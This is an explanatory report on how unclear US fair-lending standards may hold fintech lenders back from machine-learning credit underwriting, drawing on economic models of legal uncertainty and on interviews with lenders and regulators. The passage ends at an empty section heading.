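# Legal and regulatory uncertainty as a barrier to machine-learning underwriting by fintech lenders, and how it might be reduced

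## Machine-learning underwriting and the rules that apply to it

In machine-learning underwriting, a lender decides whether to lend to an applicant, and at what price, using a statistical model that learns patterns from the repayment of past loans. Fintech lenders are technology-based firms, usually nonbanks, that lend online, either alone or through a partner bank. They adopted machine-learning underwriting early, while banks have moved more slowly.

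The main US statutes on credit discrimination, the Fair Housing Act of 1968 (FHA) and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA), were written when most borrowers applied in person and loan officers made the decisions. They also apply to models but do not specify how a lender should show that a model complies. A fintech lender therefore often cannot tell in advance whether a regulator or court will find its model lawful. A lender worried about this legal risk may keep an older method that predicts default less well.

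### From application to loan

Upstart, a US company founded in 2012, runs an online platform that handles the whole sequence. To borrow $10,000 without offering a house or car as security, for example, an applicant fills in an online form. Upstart tells investors that the platform then verifies the information, estimates the risk, makes an offer and, if the applicant accepts, produces the loan documents electronically. According to Upstart, more than 90% of loans go through with no human intervention by the company.

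Much of the data comes from the applicant's credit report. *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), drawn up by the nonprofit research group FinRegLab with a working group of banks, lists the usual inputs: payment history, share of available credit in use, length of credit history, mix of accounts and recent applications for new credit. A lender may add alternative data, which the Congressional Research Service's *Automation, Artificial Intelligence, and Machine Learning in Consumer Lending* (2023) defines as information that the three national credit bureaus have not traditionally used in their scores. Examples include bank-account cash flow, rent payments and education.

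Alternative data matters most for people with short credit records. About a quarter of US adults have little or no traditional credit history, and in 2020 the most common scoring models could not score roughly one adult in eight. FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* compared several models' predictions with actual repayment on accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. A machine-learning model that combined credit-bureau and cash-flow data predicted best, overall and within every subgroup, and one that used bureau data alone generally came second. Lenders can also choose the method and the data separately, by putting cash-flow data into a traditional model or applying machine learning to ordinary credit reports.

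The model turns these inputs into an estimate of default risk. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited about 80,000 personal loans from a large US fintech platform where software makes every approval and pricing decision. That platform expresses risk as a cumulative loss rate, the share of the loan it expects never to collect:

$$\frac{1}{P_0}\sum_t f(t)\,(P_t - R_t)$$

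Here P₀ is the amount lent, f(t) is the probability that the borrower defaults in period t, P_t is the principal still owed at that point, and R_t is the amount the lender expects to recover after a default. If the $10,000 loan has a 4% chance of default when $8,000 is outstanding and a 3% chance when $4,000 is outstanding, and the lender recovers nothing in either case, the expected loss is $320 plus $120, or $440, which is 4.4% of the loan.

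The platform then looks up a target return, which rises with the expected loss, and prices the loan to reach it. Other lenders apply cut-offs. In an example from FinRegLab, a lender automatically approves applicants with a score of 700 or more, rejects those below 600 and looks further at everyone in between. Prices can also depend on the score: a borrower at 760 might get a mortgage at 6%, and a borrower at 660 the same mortgage at 6.7%.

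Who makes the loan depends on the firm. Upstart has worked mainly through more than 100 partner banks and credit unions, which can set certain limits on the loans they make. KBRA, a credit-rating agency, names Cross River Bank, FinWise Bank, Customers Bank and DR Bank as the originators in Upstart's marketplace programme. The partner then keeps the loan or sells it to Upstart, which often resells it to institutional investors. According to *Who loses when Upstart becomes its own lender?* (Pape, 2026), Upstart said in August 2026 that its planned national bank would become the primary originator and replace the partner banks as lenders of record.

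### Scorecards and boosted trees

The traditional tool is a scorecard. Each characteristic of the applicant earns or loses a fixed number of points, and the lender compares the total with a threshold. Behind the points there is usually a logistic regression, which relates the probability of default p to the inputs x₁ to x_k:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_k x_k$$

Each weight β is the same for every applicant, so a reviewer can check the scorecard line by line to see whether each weight makes sense. Developers use few inputs in such models and try to avoid ones that overlap heavily. Upstart built a traditional model with seven inputs as a benchmark for its own.

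A boosted-tree model, by contrast, combines many small decision trees. Each tree sorts applicants with a series of yes-or-no splits, such as whether income exceeds a certain figure, and assigns a prediction to each final group. Boosting builds the trees in sequence, each one correcting part of the error left by the earlier trees, and the model's output is the sum of their predictions. Such a model can use hundreds of variables. Coots and colleagues audited a platform in a sector where models often use thousands.

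Much of the added accuracy comes from interactions, cases in which the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. In an example from FinRegLab, a recent missed payment on a credit card that the borrower rarely uses can indicate much less risk than one on a card in constant use. A simple scorecard might deduct 40 points in both cases. A tree can split first on how often the borrower uses the card, then deduct the equivalent of 10 points for the rarely used card and 60 for the one in constant use. Trees can also capture relationships that change direction. For example, borrowers who use a moderate share of their available credit may be safer than those who use almost none or nearly all of it.

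A developer can build some of this into a scorecard by hand, usually by making separate scorecards for different segments of applicants. Most segmented models have fewer than a dozen segments, whereas a learning algorithm may test and keep hundreds of variations.

Interactions also make the model hard to inspect. The effect of a missed payment, for example, depends on the rest of the applicant's file. A model with 300 variables has 44,850 possible pairs and nearly 4.5 million possible triples, far more than anyone could review one at a time. Two inputs that look harmless separately may together indicate an applicant's race or sex. Developers can limit the problem by using shallower trees and fewer inputs. Accuracy does not always require an opaque model. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* cites scholars who think black-box models are probably no more accurate than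 interpretable ones on the tabular data lenders mostly use.

Estimates of the benefit vary widely. In simulations at risk thresholds mainstream lenders would likely use, FinRegLab found that machine learning raised approval rates by as much as 4%, which at 2023 volumes would mean about two million more credit card accounts and 150,000 more mortgages. Upstart's *2025 Access to Credit Report* reports 41% more approvals than its seven-input benchmark, with average annual rates 33% lower. Upstart ran that simulation itself, on people who had applied through its platform and against a benchmark it designed, so the result gives little idea of what an ordinary bank would gain by switching.

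Usage figures are also imprecise. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 54% of the financial firms it surveyed used AI for credit risk modelling at the pilot stage or beyond. The share of US lenders that use AI to approve or refuse applicants could be much lower, because the survey was worldwide, it counted pilots, and credit risk modelling covers more than decisions on applications. The volume is still considerable. FinRegLab's *The Use of Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2021) already reported tens of thousands of applications a week, and Upstart's *2025 Annual Report* records an 86% rise in the company's lending volume in one year.

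### Three legal demands on the model

The same basic US legal requirements apply whether a lender uses a scorecard or a boosted-tree model. First, the lender must not discriminate. ECOA covers every kind of credit and protects characteristics that include race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. The FHA also bans discrimination in mortgages and other housing transactions, so the $10,000 unsecured loan falls under ECOA alone. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes Regulation B, the detailed rule that implements ECOA.

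The lender must also explain refusals. ECOA entitles a refused applicant to an adverse action notice that gives the specific principal reasons, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a similar list of key factors when a credit score contributed to the refusal or to a higher price. These reasons are harder to work out when no input has a fixed weight.

The third demand, model risk management, applies directly to banks. Supervisors expect a bank to validate, document and monitor the models it relies on. However, the current guidance, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), sets no enforceable standards and is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The demand affects a fintech firm indirectly, because its partner bank has to oversee outside suppliers, including the firm.

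### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Discrimination law in lending rests on two doctrines. Disparate treatment means basing a credit decision on a protected characteristic, even without prejudice or conscious intent to discriminate. A model that uses race as an input would fall under this doctrine, and one that uses an obvious stand-in for race could too. Lenders guard against this by screening variables. According to a former regulator cited in *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), institutions often keep green, yellow and red lists: green variables have a clear connection with credit, yellow ones need more analysis, and red ones may not enter a model at all.

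The disparate-impact doctrine covers neutral practices that disproportionately harm a protected group without sufficient justification. The CFPB removed the provisions supporting this doctrine from Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026 (Orrick, *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions*, 2026). However, the agency cannot amend ECOA itself, and courts have consistently read that statute to include disparate impact.

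A disparity does not by itself break the law. Suppose a lender refuses everyone who has spent less than three years in their current job, and as a result approves 60% of men and 42% of women. A disparate-impact claim would proceed in three steps:

1. **Disparity.** The claimant identifies the specific practice, here the three-year requirement, and shows that it produces a statistically significant gap. Women's approval rate is 0.70 of men's, a figure known as the adverse impact ratio.
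2. **Business justification.** The lender shows that the requirement serves a legitimate need, for example with data showing that people who changed jobs recently default more often.
3. **Less discriminatory alternative.** The lender can still lose if another practice would meet that need comparably well with a smaller gap. Suppose that twelve months of steady deposits into a bank account predict repayment just as accurately, and that a lender using them would approve 59% of men and 54% of women. The ratio rises to 0.92, and the three-year requirement becomes hard to defend.

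Even in this simple case, lawyers disagree about the second step. Coots and colleagues maintain that creditworthiness is the only business objective courts have accepted as justifying disparities in lending. They cite a 2008 Massachusetts decision, *Miller v. Countrywide Bank*, which rejected a defence based on "market forces". *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* describes business necessity more broadly, giving cost and profitability as examples. Some lenders in the study by Black and colleagues were comfortable justifying a disparity by the profit they would otherwise lose. On the narrower view, a lender would struggle to justify disparities caused by a model that sets prices partly by how likely a customer is to shop around. Coots and colleagues expect the older cases to extend to algorithmic pricing, but nobody had litigated the point when they wrote.

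### Who can act against a lender

Four kinds of enforcer can take action against a lender. The CFPB writes rules for banks and nonbanks and can enforce them against both, but its power to examine a firm depends on the firm's charter, activities and size. Bank supervisors, such as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) for national banks, examine the institutions they oversee. State attorneys general enforce their own states' laws. National Mortgage Professional, a trade publication, lists New Jersey, California, New York, Colorado and Illinois as states whose laws can apply to algorithmic lending. Finally, people who have suffered discrimination can sue under both ECOA and the FHA.

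Routine examination sets lending apart from employment, where enforcement of the federal ban on discrimination depends almost entirely on complaints. A worker who suspects discrimination has to go to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates and then either sues or tells the worker that they may sue. Financial regulators can inspect a lender's practices without a complaint or any suspicion of wrongdoing, direct the lender to fix weaknesses, and move to formal enforcement if it does not.

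Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators, and found that regulators' examinations drove lenders' fair-lending work far more than the threat of private lawsuits did. One lawyer said, "we go through fair lending exams all the time." Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a dedicated fair-lending unit, which firms not covered by fair-lending laws often lack. The sample included nobody from smaller institutions, and the interviews predate the change to Regulation B, so the findings best describe large lenders under the earlier federal policy.

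A lender also learns from examinations which methods its examiners accept, but the process is confidential, so competitors do not see the results. The Congressional Research Service notes that regulators may monitor some nonbank fintech firms less than traditional banks, so those firms probably have fewer chances to learn what examiners accept. Examiners' standards can also change quickly. Before it amended Regulation B, the CFPB announced in a memo that it would no longer pursue bias assessments "based solely on statistical evidence", which in effect ended its reviews for disparate impact.

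### Strict rules and unclear rules

Lenders may object to a rule because it is strict or because it is unclear, but only an unclear rule creates legal uncertainty. The ban on using race as an input is strict and may make a lender's model less accurate, but the lender can measure the loss, remove the variable and know that it has complied with that part of the law. If regulators set a strict minimum adverse impact ratio, such as 0.90, every lender could likewise calculate whether its model passed.

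The third step of the disparate-impact test is unclear because an alternative must serve the lender's purpose comparably well, but no regulator has said how much accuracy it can lose and still count as comparable. Black and colleagues found that some firms would consider models within one or two per cent of the original's performance, while others would accept no loss. Two lenders with identical models and disparities could therefore disagree about whether they had to change anything, and neither could be sure it was right.

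The two complaints call for different remedies. Relaxing a strict rule means giving up some protection for borrowers, but an unclear rule can be clarified without weakening it, because a demanding threshold would give lenders as much certainty as a lenient one. Several of the practitioners whom Black and colleagues interviewed said they were eager for regulators to name a figure. Others had used the freedom that unclear rules left them. One engineer's firm had replaced the usual procedure of removing one variable at a time with a newer technique that, the engineer said, reduced disparities far more. Black and colleagues suspect that a fixed list of approved methods might have ruled out such experiments.

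## How an unclear legal standard becomes a decision not to adopt

A lender that is unsure where the legal limit lies has to decide how close to it to go, and whether to use a machine-learning model at all. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, Calfee and Craswell (1985) worked out how close a profit-seeking firm would go. Their analysis concerns vague standards in general, such as the duty to take "reasonable" care, and their example is a railway whose sparks may set fire to nearby fields. Lenders make similar calculations. Black and colleagues found that a lender's business side weighs the cost of reducing a disparity against the cost of a possible violation, and may overrule the fair-lending team.

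### How close to the line a lender goes

Calfee and Craswell describe the firm's behaviour with a single variable, x. Higher values benefit the firm and harm other people. For a lender, x could be the gap in approval rates, in percentage points, that its model leaves between a protected group and other applicants. Three quantities depend on x:

- **B(x)** is the lender's benefit. Closing a gap takes effort and may cost accuracy, so B rises with x, but by less and less.
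- **L(x)** is the expected harm to borrowers, which rises with x by more and more.
- **F(x)** is the probability that a court will find the lender liable. The lender does not know where the court will draw the line, so F(x) is the chance that the line turns out to lie below x.

The best level for society, x\*, is where an extra point of gap adds as much benefit as harm, or B′(x\*) = L′(x\*), where the prime marks a rate of change. If the legal limit were exactly x\* and everyone knew it, the lender would choose x\*, because it would pay nothing up to the limit and the full social cost of going further.

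Now suppose that the line is uncertain and that a liable lender pays for all the harm, L(x). Calfee and Craswell call this full damages. The lender's expected profit is

$$P(x) = B(x) - F(x)L(x)$$

and its rate of change is

$$P'(x) = B'(x) - F(x)L'(x) - F'(x)L(x)$$

At x\*, L′ can replace B′, because the two are equal there:

$$P'(x^*) = [1-F(x^*)]\,L'(x^*) - F'(x^*)\,L(x^*)$$

The lender profits by letting the gap grow beyond x\* if the result is positive, and by shrinking it below x\* if the result is negative.

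The term [1−F(x\*)]L′(x\*) encourages too little care, because the lender pays for the harm from an extra point of gap only if the court finds it liable. The term F′(x\*)L(x\*) encourages too much care. Each point by which the lender narrows the gap lowers its chance of liability by F′, and a lender that avoids liability saves the whole of L, including the harm that a lawful gap would also have caused.

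Suppose that the harm at x\* is $10 million, an extra point of gap adds $1 million, and the chance of liability is 50%, so L = 10, L′ = 1 and F = 0.5. If each extra point also raises the chance of liability by ten percentage points, F′ is 0.1 and the result is 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5. Narrowing the gap by one point costs the lender about $1 million in lost benefit but saves $1.5 million in expected damages, $0.5 million because the harm is smaller and $1 million because liability is less likely. The lender will therefore be more cautious than is socially worthwhile. If F′ is only 0.02, the result is 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3. Narrowing the gap by one point then saves only $0.7 million, which is less than it costs, so the lender leaves too wide a gap.

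F′ depends on how far apart the possible lines are. If the line is equally likely to fall anywhere in a band ten points wide, F′ is 0.1. If the band is 50 points wide, F′ is 0.02. Moderate uncertainty can thus make a lender too cautious, while extreme uncertainty makes it careless. Calfee and Craswell show that excess caution can result even when courts are unbiased, as in both cases here, where the line is as likely to be too lenient as too strict. They also show that risk aversion increases this caution, since a firm that fears a large loss will spend more to make one less likely.

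The incentive to excess caution disappears under what they call incremental damages. A liable lender then pays only for the harm beyond what the widest lawful gap would have caused, or L(x) − L(z), where z is the line the court settles on. The rate of change of profit at x\* becomes

$$P'(x^*) = [1-F(x^*)]\,L'(x^*)$$

which is +0.5 in the example, whatever the value of F′. A lender just over the line owes almost nothing, so it gains little by moving to the safe side. Only the chance of escaping liability still affects its choice, and that encourages too little care.

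However, a lender found liable usually loses more than the damages. Even a slight violation may bring legal fees, bad publicity and an order to stop using the model. Calfee and Craswell add such a fixed penalty, D, to incremental damages, which changes the result to [1−F(x\*)]L′(x\*) − F′(x\*)D. With F′ at 0.1, any fixed penalty above $5 million brings back excess caution.

Heavier penalties can make matters worse. Economists have traditionally advised dividing damages by the probability of punishment, to make up for the violators who escape. In the example, this would double damages. But under full damages with F′ at 0.1, the multiplier that leads the lender to x\* is 1/(0.5 + 1.0), or about 0.67, so damages should fall by a third.

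### Adopting now or waiting

A lender can also avoid the problem by keeping its scorecard. People can be too cautious about a lawful act when a court may punish it by mistake. Calfee and Craswell note that excess caution has no meaning in a choice such as whether to murder, and earlier economic models of deterrence usually gave people only two options of this kind. *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) analyses an authority that cannot perfectly distinguish harmful acts from harmless ones. The risk of a mistaken penalty leads some people to give up harmless acts. Requiring stronger evidence reduces this chilling effect but also weakens the deterrence of harmful acts. In lending, the chilled act would be using a lawful model that a court might wrongly condemn.

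The lender can also postpone its decision. Suppose a new model would be worth $6 million to the lender and liability would cost it $40 million. The probability of liability is either 5% or 25%, depending on how courts interpret the law, and the lender thinks the two are equally likely. The expected cost of liability is then either $2 million or $10 million.

| Choice | If the probability is 5% | If the probability is 25% | Average |
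|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | +$4 million | −$4 million | $0 |
| Wait for the law to settle, then decide | +$4 million | $0 (keep the scorecard) | +$2 million |

Before the cost of delay, waiting is worth $2 million more than adopting now, because a lender that waits can decide not to adopt if the law turns out to be unfavorable. If the lender knew the probability was 15%, the average of the two, adopting would still be worth $0 and waiting would add nothing, so the value of waiting comes entirely from the uncertainty.

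A lender may do better to wait even if a model looks profitable on average. If the gain were $8 million, adopting now would be worth $2 million and waiting $3 million, so the lender would wait unless the delay cost it more than $1 million. With no cost of delay, it would adopt at once only if the gain reached $10 million, enough to cover the expected liability in the worse case. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) pointed out that, for investment in general, investing whenever benefits exceed costs leaves out the value of waiting.

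Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, names two conditions that must hold for waiting to be worthwhile: the firm cannot recover what it spends, and it can delay the spending. Both mostly hold for underwriting models. A lender can stop using a model, but it cannot recover the cost of building and validating it, and it can still face claims over decisions already made.

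Stokey (2013), in *Wait-and-See*, adds that delay makes sense only if the opportunity will still be there later. In that analysis, a firm facing a possible tax change stops investing for a time, then carries out its postponed projects in a burst once it knows the new rate. If rivals could take the same projects, firms would compete to be first and would not delay. An established bank with loyal customers and a working scorecard can probably wait, but a fintech firm that competes for every applicant, and whose business depends on its model, is much less able to. This may be one reason fintech firms adopted machine learning before banks did.

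Waiting also makes sense only if the uncertainty is likely to end fairly soon. In the $8 million example, at a discount rate of 10% a year, the $3 million from waiting is worth less than the $2 million from adopting now if the law takes more than about four years to settle. A pending decision can therefore delay adoption more than a standard that has been vague for decades and will probably stay so. The CFPB's April 2026 amendments to Regulation B gave lenders such a decision to wait for. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it remains unclear whether courts will agree with the agency's interpretations.

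Courts can settle the law only if someone brings a case. Lang (2016), in *Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen*, observes that a firm that tries out a controversial practice bears any penalty itself, while every other firm learns from the ruling. Each lender would therefore prefer a competitor to go first, and if they all wait, the courts may never rule.

One possible compromise is a limited trial. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares deploying an AI system at once, running a pilot and waiting, when nobody knows how fast the technology will improve. Greater uncertainty raises the value of both piloting and waiting, but piloting is better than waiting only if the skills the firm builds are worth more than the pilot costs. Legal uncertainty differs because a pilot can show a lender how accurate its model is and how large a disparity it produces, but not what a court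 will consider lawful.

### Why lenders favour the old scorecard

The old scorecard also carries legal risk, which the waiting example leaves out. If keeping the scorecard carries a 5% chance of the same $40 million liability, its expected cost is $2 million, and the advantage of waiting over adopting the $6 million model falls from $2 million to $1 million. The scorecard may become riskier once a better model exists, because a claimant could point to that model as a less discriminatory alternative.

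Lenders tend to regard familiar methods as safe because examiners have seen them before and raised no objection. Black and colleagues found that firms were reluctant to update their procedures for reducing bias without explicit approval from a regulator, even when their own staff thought the procedures were outdated. One engineer said that a department cannot easily propose an improvement while maintaining that it already does everything the law requires. Personal incentives may also matter, since a manager who approves a new model may be blamed if it fails, while most of the gain goes to the firm. Interviewees from several professions in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) expressed similar worries about reputation and legal liability.

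Testing a new model creates a different risk, because the results may become evidence against the lender. In the US, the self-test privilege lets a lender withhold certain results from regulators and claimants in ECOA cases. But it covers only tests that produce new information, such as those using fictitious applicants. The CFPB's official commentary on Regulation B excludes statistical analysis of existing loan files, which is the usual way to check a model for disparities. The Federal Reserve Board also left reviews of loan files out of the original privilege rule, which took effect in January 1998.

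Even a test that qualifies for the privilege has only limited protection. If the results show that a violation is more likely than not, the lender must take corrective action to keep the privilege. It loses the privilege if it uses the results in its own defence, and the privilege does not apply to suits brought only under state law. A lender may still be able to invoke attorney-client privilege. The April 2026 amendments seem to have left these provisions unchanged, since the three changes Greenberg Traurig lists concern disparate impact, statements that discourage applicants, and special-purpose credit programmes.

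A lender that finds a disparity and does nothing about it may thus be worse off in court than one that never looked. A lawyer interviewed by Black and colleagues said that testing without a legal mandate could add to a firm's legal risk. But avoiding tests is a poor defence, because the loan files have no protection and a claimant who obtains them can run the same analysis. Tests can also help a lender under examination. Another lawyer's firm documented its searches for less discriminatory models to show examiners it had done the work. That benefit has probably shrunk now that the CFPB no longer looks for disparate impact, while private claimants and state authorities can still use the records.

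Legal costs also weigh more heavily on small lenders, because much of the cost does not depend on how many loans a lender makes. A $500,000 legal review adds $1 per loan for a lender that makes 500,000 loans a year, and $100 per loan for one that makes 5,000. That $100 is 1% of a $10,000 loan.

The effect of a large potential liability on a small firm is harder to predict. A $40 million judgment would bankrupt a firm worth $10 million, and fear of bankruptcy may make its managers cautious. But the owners cannot lose more than $10 million, so at a 15% probability their expected loss is only $1.5 million, compared with the $6 million gain. A small fintech firm may therefore be more willing to take the risk than its partner bank, which has more to lose.

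### When uncertainty is harmless or useful

Legal uncertainty does not always make a firm worse off, according to Baker and Raskolnikov's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*. Assuming that the firm cares only about average profit, they conclude that the effect depends on what the firm is uncertain about and on how the authorities enforce the law.

Uncertainty about the standard hurts a lender if enforcers concentrate on the worst violations. Suppose that a lender removes 50% of a disparity and that its chance of facing enforcement equals the amount by which it falls short of the legal requirement. If the law certainly requires 50%, the lender is safe. If the law is equally likely to require 30% or 70%, the lender gains nothing in the lenient case but faces a 20% chance of enforcement in the strict one. Its overall risk is now 10%, although the average requirement is still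 50%. With a $40 million penalty, the uncertainty costs it an expected $4 million. Penalties that increase with the size of the violation have the same effect. If neither the chance of enforcement nor the penalty rises with the size of the violation, more uncertainty may help or hurt the lender.

Fair-lending enforcement probably belongs in the harmful category, because examiners and claimants have good reason to pursue the largest disparities first. The result would also explain why firms sometimes prefer a clear rule to a lenient one. Baker and Raskolnikov cite a survey of 2,580 businesses in which three quarters said they would accept higher taxes in return for clearer guidance on tax planning.

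By contrast, they find that uncertainty about the chance of detection or the size of the penalty is harmless. A penalty that is equally likely to be $20 million or $60 million costs the firm the same on average as a certain $40 million. But the firm in their analysis chooses its level of compliance once and cannot wait. If a firm can wait to learn the size of the penalty, this uncertainty also delays adoption. Suppose a model gains the firm $6 million and carries a 15% probability of liability. The model is worth $3 million if the penalty is $20 million and −$3 million if it is $60 million. Adopting now is therefore worth $0 on average, while waiting is worth $1.5 million because the firm adopts only if the penalty turns out to be the smaller one.

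Uncertainty can even benefit a firm that will not act without a regulator's prior approval. If a cautious regulator approves only proposals that clearly exceed the legal requirement, it will reject one that just meets a known requirement. Under a vague standard, the regulator may settle on a lower requirement and approve the same proposal. This could apply to a lender that seeks a no-action letter before using a model, but most lenders need no prior approval. Baker and Raskolnikov also concede that this regulatory behavior is difficult to prove, and they rely partly on private conversations with former officials.

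Lang makes a broader case and directly models a yes-or-no decision. An authority sets a threshold but cannot see how much each firm would gain by acting. If the threshold is clear and the penalty is high enough, every firm below the threshold acts and no firm above it does, regardless of how much each would gain. Some uncertainty about the threshold can improve the selection. Suppose two lenders face a $40 million penalty for exceeding the threshold. The first has a disparity just below it and would gain $6 million by adopting its model, while the second has a disparity just above it and would gain $30 million. Under a clear rule, only the first adopts. If uncertainty instead gives the first a 25% chance of a penalty, an expected cost of $10 million, and the second a 60% chance, an expected cost of $24 million, only the second adopts. Since the two disparities are nearly equal, society gets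 a larger benefit for about the same harm.

Lang's result holds only if the uncertainty is not too large and the authority has set the threshold in the best place. US regulators have not set a threshold for lost accuracy. Lang also assumes that, among firms in similar circumstances, private gain is unrelated to harm. In lending the two may go together, for example when a model earns more by charging higher prices to borrowers who do not shop around. A lender may also gain $30 million only because it is large. If the penalty is the same for everyone, uncertainty will drive out small lenders with equally good models. Lang does not recommend making laws vague on purpose, and warns that firms may waste money on safeguards and evidence.

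*Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* (Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci, 2024) defends vague standards on the ground that firms have different costs of taking care. Under a clear minimum, even firms with widely different costs all do exactly what the rule requires. If the minimum adverse impact ratio were 0.90, a lender that could reach 0.97 at low cost would have no legal reason to exceed 0.90. Under a vague standard, it would still reduce its legal risk by going further, while a lender with higher costs would stop earlier. Firms may also judge what is "reasonable" partly by their own circumstances, so that those with low costs expect to be held to a higher standard. But Black and colleagues found that some lenders used the lack of clear requirements to justify doing the bare minimum.

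These defences of uncertainty mostly concern firms that know the effects of their conduct but not how the authorities will judge it. Lang summarises work on competition law by Katsoulacos and Ulph, who found that this kind of uncertainty can raise or lower welfare, but that welfare falls when firms do not know how much harm they cause. A lender that avoids testing its model because it fears the records testing would create does not know how much harm the model causes.

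## Evidence that uncertainty holds lenders back

Most of the evidence that legal uncertainty discourages machine-learning underwriting comes from statements by lenders and their advisers. Interviews show in detail how vague standards affect the way firms test their models, but not how many firms have kept a scorecard instead of adopting machine learning because of those standards. The closest evidence to causal is a randomised experiment on managers outside finance, which varied what they read about the law rather than how clear the law was.

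### What fintech lenders told the GAO

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit agency, interviewed 11 fintech lenders for *Financial Technology* (2018), which covered personal, small-business and student loans. Nine of the 11 said that more guidance would help clear up regulatory uncertainty, and some called that uncertainty a barrier to innovations that would widen access to credit. Banks that worked with fintech lenders told GAO they also wanted to know how regulators viewed alternative data so they could manage those partnerships better.

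Nine out of 11 is a high proportion, but the sample was very small and GAO did not draw it at random. A lender also has nothing to lose by saying that guidance would help, so the answer does not show that guidance would have changed its lending. The guidance concerned alternative data rather than machine learning as such, and a lender can use alternative data in an ordinary scorecard. GAO could interview only firms that were already lending, so the sample excluded any that had stayed out of the market for fear of the law.

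Despite legal and regulatory uncertainty, the lenders in the sample increased their personal lending from $2.5 billion in 2013 to $17.7 billion in 2017. They might have grown faster or lent to different people under clearer rules.

GAO recommended that the CFPB and three banking regulators (the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the OCC) tell lenders and their partner banks in writing how they could appropriately use alternative data. In December 2019 the four agencies and the National Credit Union Administration issued a joint statement that described some benefits and risks of such data and encouraged firms to use it responsibly. GAO found that the statement gave no specific direction. The agencies asked the public for information about AI in 2021. In 2023 the banking regulators issued guidance on banks' dealings with outside firms, but it does not specifically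 discuss alternative data or fintech partnerships.

As of March 2026, GAO still listed the recommendation to the CFPB as open and the other three as open but partially addressed. A lender that decided in December 2018 to wait for specific direction before using alternative data would by then have waited more than seven years. Few firms can wait that long, which may be why fintech lenders complained about the uncertainty but went ahead anyway.

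### How vague standards affect lenders' testing

Black and colleagues give a much fuller picture of what happens inside firms. They approached more than 100 practitioners through professional networks and referrals, and 35 people from dozens of organisations agreed to talk for up to an hour each. They then coded about 38 hours of recordings and grouped the codes into themes. This method is good at showing how a practice works and why people follow it, but it cannot show how common it is among lenders.

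Nearly everyone at a regulated lender believed that the firm had to test its models for discrimination, but they disagreed on how. Some firms calculated adverse impact ratios, and others compared the average scores of different groups. One institution compared the default rates its model predicted for each group with past rates, and treated the model as low-risk if it did not widen the historical gap between groups. A model could pass that check and still approve women at 70% of the rate for men, which another firm might regard as a serious disparity. One lawyer complained that regulators had provided "still no metrics or no concrete, crispy, guidance". An engineer said that any reasonable method would do, because no official one existed.

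Firms' tolerances for lost accuracy differed and were hard to compare, because firms measured accuracy in different ways. Some used the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Others used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative score distributions, and others forecast the loss in dollars. One consultant called the question of how much loss to permit "the source of half of my misery in life." Within a firm, model developers and fair-lending staff usually had to argue it out case by case.

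These arguments were not always consistent. An interviewee described developers who had a model with a KS of 0.50 and would reject a fairer alternative with a KS of 0.49. Yet lenders may let a model in use deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it. With a 2.5% tolerance, the original model's KS could fall to about 0.488, below that of the rejected alternative. Most interviewees blamed the lack of a common threshold partly on regulators' silence, though some also blamed the habits that data scientists acquire in training.

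Lenders' practices converged where a regulator had indicated what it would accept. Outside mortgage lending, lenders seldom know an applicant's race, so they have to estimate it to test for racial disparities. After the CFPB published a white paper on a method that infers race from surname and address, many firms adopted it. This is the best evidence in the study that guidance changes what lenders do. But firms that could rely on the estimates had less reason to get better data by asking borrowers their race.

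#### Newer methods that firms were afraid to use

The clearest example in the interviews of uncertainty deterring firms is their reluctance to adopt newer methods for reducing bias. These methods often use data on race or sex while a model is being developed. Firms worried that a court would treat this as disparate treatment, even if the finished model never used those characteristics and the purpose was to narrow a gap between groups. One interviewee said regulators have encouraged lenders to reduce bias but "haven't fully signed off on" many of the methods for doing it.

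Black and colleagues think that a careful legal review would clear many of these methods. If they are right, lenders are avoiding lawful methods because they fear being penalised by mistake, as deterrence theory predicts. But these methods are ways of making models fairer, and a firm can avoid them and still use machine learning to approve and refuse applicants. Guidance might not remove the fear entirely, since the regulators in the study recognised that they could not settle the conflict between the two discrimination doctrines by themselves.

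#### Keeping builders and testers apart

The same fear affects how lenders organise their staff. Many firms give data on race and sex only to a separate testing team, so that nobody can accuse the model's builders of using it. In some firms the builders are not allowed to see the test results either. An engineer said that after a bad result the builders "would just be told to change the model", without learning what to change. They could try a few revisions of a scorecard with seven inputs and send each one back for testing, but guessing takes far longer when a model has hundreds of interacting variables.

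Another interviewee said that the arrangement in effect required two complete modelling teams. One engineer had pushed for model builders to consider fairness from the start, made little progress, and left the company partly for that reason. Separation therefore probably makes machine learning more expensive relative to a scorecard. Legal doubt could discourage adoption in this way even if no one decides that a model is unlawful. The researchers did not measure the cost or ask lenders to compare it with the expected gain.

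Some firms have begun to relax the rule. In one arrangement, developers choose their best-performing model and then test it for bias themselves. Another lender gives its developers a tool that estimates bias without revealing anyone's race or sex, but limits how often they can run it. The lender's lawyer feared that a developer who ran it 150 times could in effect recover the demographic information.

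#### Room to experiment and room to do little

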